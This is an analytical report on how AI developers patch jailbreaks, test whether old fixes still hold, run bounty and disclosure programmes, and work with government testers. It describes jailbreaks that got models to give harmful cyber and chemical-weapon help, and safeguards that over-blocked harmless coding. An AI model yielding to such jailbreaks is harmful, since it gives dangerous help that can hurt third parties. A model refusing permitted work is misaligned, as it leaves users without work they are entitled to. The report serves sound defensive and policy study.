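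Retraining the input classifier worked best. It cut the success rate by 99.6% on average for new attacks of the kinds the classifier had been trained on, and by 93.6% for versions the researchers had altered by changing the disguise or adding a second trick.

These percentages measure the drop in an attack's success rate, not the share of attempts blocked. If an attack used to work half the time, a 99.6% cut leaves a success rate of 0.2%, so an attacker who copies the original attack would need 500 tries on average. A 93.6% cut leaves 3.2%, so an attacker who alters it would need about 31. Small changes to an attack can therefore undo much of a patch's benefit, even when both percentages look high.

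Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the team trained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated to make up the same amount of data, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets. With the full 1,000 imitations per trick, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Automatically written text filters, which look for patterns of characters, also did well on familiar attacks, but their performance fell much more than the classifier's on altered ones. A filter like this may be good enough to contain a jailbreak for a few days.

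Peng and colleagues kept the retrained classifier's threshold at a level meant to leave refusals unchanged, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. They note that the increase was small partly because the retraining included harmless requests from WildChat, the collection they also used to measure refusals, while the original classifier had probably never seen it.

The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers could study the patched system and adapt, perhaps by exploiting the patching method itself. The approach depends on the company noticing the jailbreak and on one success doing little damage. The second condition fails when an attacker needs only one dangerous answer, because they get it before the retraining starts.

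A later result is somewhat reassuring about unfamiliar attackers. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. The best probe on its own let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed while refusing 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the exchanges were a fixed collection, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers would stop new attackers who adapt to them.

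### What the Fable 5 patch cost

Fable 5's safeguards already blocked a good deal of harmless work before the June patch. Anthropic said at launch that Opus 4.8 took over during fewer than 5% of sessions on average, SecurityBrief Asia reported, but blocking was much more common in some fields than in others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which put it in second place. When they counted its refusals as wrong answers, it fell to 55.56% and 94th place.

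The classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon technique then diverted more of users' routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. In one test of long tasks, described in the same article, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on those diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lose. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

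Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards first. On August 7 it announced that it had rewritten the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from more accurate classification and how much, if any, came from looser limits on what the classifier allows.

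The cyber safeguards followed with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim. Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in software, so part of the drop comes from Anthropic permitting more requests, not from the classifier making fewer errors. The June patch had also increased false positives, which raised the starting point for the comparison.

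Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the new boundary. Anyone may use the model to find flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocks its use for writing exploits and for finding flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

In the June dispute, the Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws in source code. Less than three months later, Anthropic was letting anyone use a more capable model for that. Of the outputs in the Amazon report, only the exploit demonstration would clearly still be off limits. That fits Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, although Anthropic decided what to allow both times. It also means that the company and its users bore the burden of a patch that mostly blocked something Anthropic soon decided to allow.

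### How a fix gets lost

A new base model can undo a patch even if the rules stay the same. A probe reads one model's internal activations, which differ in the next model, so the developer has to train a new probe and check that it catches the old attacks. A separate classifier that reads only text is easier to carry over to a new model.

The new model's own refusals may also be weaker. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation a little more readily than Opus 5. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models interpret disguised requests better, so a jailbreak left unpatched because it produced nonsense on last year's model may produce good answers on this year's.

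Retraining a classifier for one purpose can weaken it for another. Each of Anthropic's updates in August and September aimed to let more harmless requests through, and any such update could also let through a few old jailbreaks. The risk is greatest for attacks disguised as ordinary work, since they resemble the requests the company is trying to unblock.

A fix may also not reach every platform that offers the model. This risk was low after the June shutdown, because the order had taken Fable 5 down everywhere and Anthropic could restart each cloud service with the new classifier. But companies apply most patches while the model is running. If a company updates its own website on Monday and a cloud partner follows on Friday, attackers have four days to use the jailbreak through the partner. Fable 5.1 arrived on all platforms on the same day, which gave its safeguards a common starting point.

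Whether a patch holds can depend on product settings, even on one platform. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. A business that uses the model through the API with its own system prompt may not get that benefit. Engineers who test a patch only on the company's website could easily miss a product where it doesn't work.

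### Replaying old jailbreaks

A developer can check whether past jailbreaks work again by replaying them against every new model, classifier and product. To do this, it stores each jailbreak with the date, the platform, the safeguards that failed and the output obtained. Programmers do the same for bugs with a regression suite, a collection of tests for every past bug that they rerun before each release.

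Replaying each old jailbreak once isn't enough to show that its patch still holds, because a jailbreak that has come back may work only occasionally. To have a 95% chance of catching one that succeeds on 5% of tries, a tester has to run it 59 times. For 200 old jailbreaks, that is 11,800 conversations, which a program can run. If the model judging the results wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, people will have about 118 false alarms to read.

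The expected result of each test has to change when the rules do. If Anthropic replayed the Amazon prompts on Fable 5.1 and expected a refusal every time, the code reviews would count as failures even though the company now permits them. The test suite should mark those as allowed and keep testing the exploit demonstration. It should also keep attacks that once got past the safeguards but produced useless answers, in case a stronger model gives useful ones.

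The danger of any such suite is overfitting. If engineers train the classifier on the stored jailbreaks, it will pass the tests, but they will learn little about how it handles new attacks. Holding back some prompts at random doesn't solve this, because one attacker's prompts resemble each other. Cunningham and colleagues used a better method, holding back everything from certain red-teamers. However, they chose the mix of probe and classifier that scored best on the held-back set, which slightly inflates the result, though an equal mix did almost as well. A held-back set also becomes a weaker test each time engineers study the failures on it and retrain, so they need to add new attacks.

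A good test suite has an open part, which engineers may train on and which the classifier should always pass, and a hidden part, which estimates how well the patches generalise. A low score on the open part means an old fix has failed. A lower score on the hidden part than on the open part suggests that the classifier has memorised its training examples.

In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that its classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cyber requests, which presumably means that they flagged every one. Anthropic also tested the safeguards with adaptive attacks, hired two outside organisations to attack them, and had Gray Swan run automated attacks. It concludes that jailbreaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out jailbreaks rated high or below.

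A model can score well on tests of harmful requests even if an old jailbreak still works on it, and testers looking for new attacks may never retry the old ones. OpenAI came closer to publishing a retest of an old jailbreak in its system card for GPT-5.6, where it ran the same universal jailbreak before and after its fixes, but this covered only one jailbreak over a short period. To show that a fix lasts, a developer would have to keep running the same jailbreak on later models and report the results.

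### How quickly can developers fix a jailbreak?

Anthropic has promised a fast response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it has confirmed the severity, but the promise includes no deadline for confirming the severity or finishing the repair. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI describes a rapid feedback loop with one government tester, UK AISI, but that description doesn't commit OpenAI to responding quickly to everyone who reports a jailbreak.

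Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, criticise current practice in an article for AI Frontiers. They write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Google warns users on its form for reporting illegal content that submitting it doesn't guarantee action.

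The article quotes Google's reason for not treating jailbreaks like ordinary bugs, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google therefore relies on reporting buttons inside its products instead of a disclosure programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute this reasoning because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are presumably referring to work like Rapid Response.

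The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides. Within 18 days of the government's order, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique, so the fix did not require long-term work. But the company was under extreme pressure, and the quick fix was imprecise. Anthropic needed until September to reduce cyber interventions, and did so partly by changing its rules.

Google's description fits some jailbreaks well. Stopping the disguised answers that defeated the 2025 classifiers required a new design that could read both sides of a conversation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared about a year after the original. Anthropic allows for such slow repairs in its draft severity scale. It had taken a shortcut itself by launching Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against some kinds of AI development work, but in June it apologised and made them visible. In the statement that Willison quotes,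 the company explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, which takes time. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined these classifiers to meet new threats.

FAR.AI's argument is stronger for most reported jailbreaks, at least for a first repair. If the classifier's input contains everything needed to identify the jailbreak, a company can write variants and retrain the classifier within days or weeks. Google is right about jailbreaks that exploit something outside the classifier's input, or that look almost exactly like honest work. Even when a repair is slow, a company still needs a proper way to receive reports, because it needs the report before it can tighten its safeguards, divert requests or ban accounts, all of which it can do on the first day.

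Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent body to publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Time to fix alone would be easy to game, because a company that blocks only the reported wording in a day would look better than one that spends two weeks blocking the whole class. The second company would look better if the body also published how often unseen variants succeed, measured after the fix and again after the next release.

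## How do reports of jailbreaks reach the people who can fix them?

Outsiders find many jailbreaks, which developers can't fix until they learn of them. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. Anthropic began testing a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. At that time, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for some jailbreaks, while Google, Meta and xAI exclude them from their bounties.

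### What each company accepts

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a permanent programme on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. Researchers must apply, and those accepted receive a list of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to the questions, and uses an internal rubric to set the amount.

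OpenAI used to run its jailbreak bounties as short campaigns. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) took applications for three weeks and asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was five biology questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent but kept it private, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

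AI Frontiers describes both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies' pages now mention only biology, so perhaps neither company would pay a researcher for a jailbreak that yields help with chemical weapons. OpenAI (2026) also opened a public safety bounty in March, which excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack another user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time.

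Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, although Google still encourages people to report them. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude jailbreaks on the grounds that users generate the content in their own session. That makes sense for a chatbot that swears, because only the person who asked sees the result, but much less sense for help with a weapon, whose victims would be other people. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, tried the feedback buttons that Google offers instead. They got no acknowledgement and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer.

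The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that Meta paid bounties only for privacy and security issues, such as ways to extract a model's training data. In August 2026, AI Frontiers still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks.

xAI gives an e-mail address for jailbreaks in its security contact file, which lists an expiry date of June 7, 2026. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and the only response was an automated one.

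| Channel | Who may report | Payment for a jailbreak | Confidentiality | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Reporter may publish at an agreed time | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
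| Google, feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | None | No published terms for jailbreaks | No published process |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | None | – | – |
| xAI, e-mail | Anyone | None | No published terms for jailbreaks | No published process |

The largest rewards for software flaws are higher than those for any jailbreak. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top payment for a software flaw to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. But only exceptional findings qualify for that much. The base payment for most critical flaws in ChatGPT is at most $30,000, so OpenAI doesn't consistently value jailbreaks less than bugs.

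Anthropic also invites reports of any jailbreak by e-mail, though its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one address and the bounty rules it posted on HackerOne in May 2026 give another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to safely disclose a weapons jailbreak to developers. Their point about legal risk is stronger. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules. A researcher who e-mails a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise applies.

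### Why Anthropic opened one channel and not the other

Anthropic launched the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. People who report jailbreaks through it don't sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Members of the biology programme may reveal only that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones".

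Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains the difference, since the risks from biology are hardly smaller. The timing is consistent with this, as Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the cyber programme when the US government lifted its export controls. The company then had strong reason to show that it took such reports seriously. The programme also covers only the model that had prompted the controls. OpenAI, which had faced no such controls, included no open channel for cyber jailbreaks in the programmes it announced in March and July, although UK AISI had repeatedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

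But Anthropic didn't invent these terms under pressure. Since at least February 2025, it had let people who reported ordinary software flaws publish at an agreed time and warn other companies, and in the summer of 2026 it extended those terms to one kind of jailbreak. Its first jailbreak bounty, in 2024, had also covered cybersecurity, and Anthropic already planned to expand that invite-only programme. Money may matter too, because a company that pays for reports can ask for silence in return, and few people would sign an NDA without being paid.

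Anthropic also has better reasons for secrecy in biology. When a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix it, which makes the model's answer much less dangerous, but nobody can patch the biology that makes a pathogen dangerous. Outside pressure probably explains why Anthropic opened the cyber channel when it did, but it doesn't explain as well why the biology channel stayed closed.

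### The complaint about confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep a jailbreak quiet while the company fixes it, but they object to agreements that continue afterwards. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under that wording, a participant who found a serious biology jailbreak would need permission to tell the public a year later that it had existed, or that OpenAI had taken six months to fix it.

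The agreements also make it harder to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. It seems clear from Anthropic's wording that a participant needs its consent to warn OpenAI, although AI Frontiers calls the participant's legal position ambiguous. Yet in its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them. Someone who did this without consent for a jailbreak from the biology programme would break the NDA.

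Another complaint is that each developer grades the reports about its own model. A company that advertises how well its safeguards resist attack has a reason to call a full success a partial one, and doing so also lets it pay a smaller bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to such an expert. They don't document a case of Anthropic or OpenAI deliberately grading a bounty report too low, but the NDAs would make such a case hard to document.

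They also suspect that companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later backed away from it. Its testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but it is also one of the two companies that pay for jailbreak reports. An overworked safety team could explain xAI's silence just as well.

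Strict terms may drive researchers away. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained about the NDA, and one who was interested in the work wrote that signing it was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many skilled people stayed out, but the risk is real because someone who dislikes the official channel can post the jailbreak on X or sell it.

### The case for keeping quiet

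A published jailbreak is dangerous because attackers can use it before the company has a fix, and can try it on other models that the finder never tested. Attackers may only need to paste text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks, so a jailbreak posted online could easily reach people who want to kill.

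The NDAs also protect classifiers that Anthropic hasn't released but sometimes tests through its programme, since attackers would benefit from knowing how the classifiers work. They protect the list of harmful questions too, which developers could no longer use as a fair test if it leaked.

Secrecy is harder to justify after a fix. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on a rival's model, or on the company's own next release if the patch isn't carried over, so there is good reason to withhold the prompt. But that doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was or how long the repair took, because those facts help an attacker very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments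 and other affected developers.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives companies another reason to keep jailbreak techniques confidential, because doing so can lower their severity ratings. This is partly fair, since fewer attackers can use a secret technique. But a company could also lower the rating of a jailbreak of its own model by having the finder sign an NDA.

### How software security handles the same conflict

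Software researchers and companies argued for years about when to publish flaws, and settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately and keeps it secret for a limited period, called the embargo, while the software maker writes and releases a fix. After that, the details are published. The embargo protects users during the repair, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw.

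A single flaw can affect many companies' products, so somebody has to contact them all and agree on a date for making it public. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988, so that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. It receives reports, works with the affected companies on fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

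Anthropic follows a similar practice when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. For flaws in its own systems, Anthropic's disclosure policy asks outsiders to wait for written notice before they publish, but sets no deadline for giving that notice. The biology programme's NDA doesn't expire, even after Anthropic has fixed the jailbreak.

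### Where models fit the method badly

A software advisory usually names the versions that have a flaw and the version that fixes it, so customers can check whether they are running an affected version. A hosted model often has no version number to check, since the developer can change the classifiers and keep the model's name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An advisory for a hosted model would have to give a date and a platform instead.

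On the other hand, users of a hosted model have nothing to install. Software makers publish flaws largely to persuade customers to update, and a developer that can update everyone itself doesn't have that reason. The embargo could therefore be shorter. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model may keep using the old copy forever, so no embargo would be long enough to ensure that every copy is fixed.

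It is also hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. In 2024, the rules for OpenAI's software bounty on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, excluded model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Resilient Cyber cites a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, which means an embargo that lasted until a model was completely secure would never end. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published the proof in June 2026.

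But coordinated disclosure doesn't need complete security. Software still has flaws after each patch, and Vassilev's result, as Resilient Cyber describes it, doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find the next working prompt. The company and the researcher could agree on a fixed date, such as 60 days after the report, or on a test, such as a maximum success rate for variants that the engineers haven't seen. OpenAI's biology bounty also weakens its earlier objection. The bounty offers $50,000 for a prompt that gets answers to all the questions, so OpenAI considers that result definite enough to pay for.

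Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are harder to handle. When a flaw is in a shared software component, a coordinator can look for products that contain it. Companies rarely reveal enough about their models and classifiers for anyone to identify the ones vulnerable to a jailbreak this way, so someone has to try it on each model, which breaks the usage rules of every company that hasn't given permission. The companies will then fix it at different speeds. Waiting for the slowest lets a developer that doesn't answer its e-mail delay publication indefinitely, but publishing sooner gives attackers a method that still works on that developer's model.

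The evidence in a jailbreak report can also be dangerous. To confirm that a biology jailbreak gives real help, an expert has to read the harmful answer and judge whether it is right, whereas a researcher can often prove a software flaw harmlessly, for example by making the program open a calculator. Whoever coordinates reports of such jailbreaks needs secure storage and suitable specialists, and most individual researchers have neither.

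### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to coordinate jailbreak reports, as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. This clearinghouse would be separate from the one planned by the US government. It would verify researchers' identities, accept reports all year and grade them against one rubric, with outside specialists checking the models' answers. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo on publication. It could also store shared data for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty from money the developers contributed.

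Under this plan, Barton-Cooper could have sent the 2025 report to a clearinghouse with known contacts at xAI and at any other company whose model had the same weakness. If xAI still hadn't acted, the clearinghouse's statistics would have shown the delay.

The plan has weaknesses. A store of working jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Developers would fund the bounties and help write the rubric, so the organisation would need some protection from their influence. Participation would be voluntary, and the companies that ignore reports today seem the least likely to join. There is some support within the industry, since AI Frontiers lists the Frontier Model Forum among the organisations with overlapping proposals.

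In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC for coordination. It gives researchers one place to report a jailbreak that affects several companies. AI Frontiers describes the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage, and gives no example of a company fixing a jailbreak because of a FLARE-AI report.

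0DIN buys reports about many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists a price of $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's guardrails. A researcher with a universal biology jailbreak could earn at least fifty times as much from OpenAI, but would have to be accepted into its programme and sign the NDA.

Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for developers to tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, in a system modeled on coordinated disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could solve much of the transfer problem for these companies without making jailbreaks public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. The companies haven't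 published how many jailbreaks they have shared or how many fixes followed.

### Numbers that nobody publishes

No developer regularly publishes how many jailbreaks outsiders report for each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. The companies do publish similar figures about other flaws. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard on the vulnerabilities that Claude finds in open-source software, with figures as of November 2. Google received more than 140 bug reports about its generative AI products, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to make a change, and Google paid out more than $50,000. Google's figures provide little information about jailbreaks, which the company excludes from its rewards.

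Raw counts of reports would be misleading by themselves. A company that pays for jailbreaks and answers its e-mail will receive more reports than one that does neither, and could look less secure. Outsiders would also need to know how many people were looking for jailbreaks, and how many days after each report the company first replied, contained the jailbreak and fixed it.

Developers would also have to explain how they count duplicates. On HackerOne, Anthropic pays one bounty for several software flaws with the same underlying cause, but engineers often can't say exactly why a jailbreak works. A hundred rewordings of one trick could therefore count as one jailbreak or as a hundred. A practical rule would be to count them as one if a patch trained on a few of them also stops the rest.

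## What can government testing before release establish?

Most reports from outsiders reach a developer after a model has been released. Government testers can start earlier and see more of the system than any customer does, so they may find a serious jailbreak in time for it to be fixed before release. How much they can learn depends on what the developer gives them.

### What testers may receive

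| What testers get | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product with every safeguard on | How hard is it for a user to get harmful help? | Which layer stopped each attack |
| The model with its safeguards removed | How much damage could a complete failure of the safeguards do? | How likely such a failure is |
| Switches for single layers | Which layer stops which attack? | How well the layers work together |
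| The classifiers' labels and the rules they enforce | Can someone who knows the design get through? | How long an outsider would need to learn as much |
| Help from the developer's engineers | Is an odd result a jailbreak, a bug or a wrong setting? | Whether the testers would have got there alone |
| An early version, weeks before release | Is there time to repair what they find? | Whether the version on sale behaves the same way |

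NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI other kinds of access, including live classifier labels and the wording of the policy.

Testers with inside information find weaknesses sooner, which the developer's engineers need, but the time they take is then a poor guide to how long an ordinary attacker would take. Testers could help the engineers and also learn what an ordinary attacker could do by starting with only a customer's account, recording how far they got, and then asking for the developer's labels and rules.

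### What the model can do, and how hard it is to reach

A statement that the government tested a model before release could refer to a capability test or a safeguard test. A capability test measures what the model can do without safeguards, and a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get the model to do those things in the product people can buy. Suppose a model without safeguards completes 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. If a freely downloadable rival completes 55, attackers would gain little even if every safeguard failed. If the rival completes only 5, the same failure would be serious. The capability test therefore shows how strong the safeguards need to be, but only a safeguard test can show whether they are that strong.

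Safeguard test results can also go out of date faster than capability test results. A model's underlying abilities stay roughly the same until the developer trains it further or someone builds better tools around it, but an engineer can change a classifier's threshold the same day a safeguard is tested.

In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a government-backed test developed with CAISI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports results for roughly 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use, and the researchers found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

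These results help show what a novice could get just by asking, but not how well the safeguards resist attack. The account of the test mentions no jailbreaks, and the developer may have intended the model to answer dual-use questions.

### The agreements with CAISI

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before a model's release, assessments afterwards and joint research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, so all five major US developers now give CAISI early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026).

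NIST's announcement specifies no minimum testing period and no consequence if a model does badly. It describes any improvements that follow as voluntary, so a company that learns of a weakness from CAISI can apparently release the model anyway. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, because Congress hasn't passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

### The June 2 order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, a week before Fable 5 went on sale. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was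 a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The length of the window was a compromise. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026) reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to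 be consulted. This gives NIST input, but the NSA makes the decision.

The 30 days in the order fall before release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports usually say. Partners may have the model for weeks before the public does, which affects how well testers can assess jailbreaks. Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos in April and launched Fable 5 in June, after doubling the number of people working on its safeguards in the last month. If a review had ended before the April preview, testers could have measured the model's capabilities but would have had little chance to attack safeguards that Anthropic was still building.

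The order never mentions jailbreaks or a model's safeguards. Testers who get access under it may well attack the safeguards, but it doesn't require anyone to. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives dangerous help with biology could fall outside the order altogether.

The order's vulnerability clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws in ordinary software, confirms them and helps to distribute patches. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a hospital's records system, the clearinghouse could help get that flaw patched, but the order doesn't give it the job of getting the jailbreak fixed. Researchers have proposed an independent clearinghouse that would do that.

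### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic made four promises to the government on June 30, the day the export controls on its models ended:

- *Access before release.* When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get both the model and its safeguards early, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- *Information about jailbreaks.* The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
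- *Resources.* It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- *A common bar.* It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools.

The first promise goes further than the executive order because it covers safeguards as well as models. The second would let officials check a patch themselves, whereas the public has to rely on the developer's 99 percent claim for Fable 5. But Anthropic promised no minimum number of days, hours or processors, and it will presumably decide for itself whether a new model advances the frontier enough to qualify.

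### A framework that nobody outside can read

Work on the order's voluntary framework continued through July. Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the government was talking with AI companies about benchmarks, timelines and access at home and abroad, and that an announcement could come within a week. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by its deadline, but Axios could not find out what it contained or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

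Officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources called the document a draft, so it may not have been as final as the White House suggested. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (Semafor). Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

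In late September the administration turned to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed and which is built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

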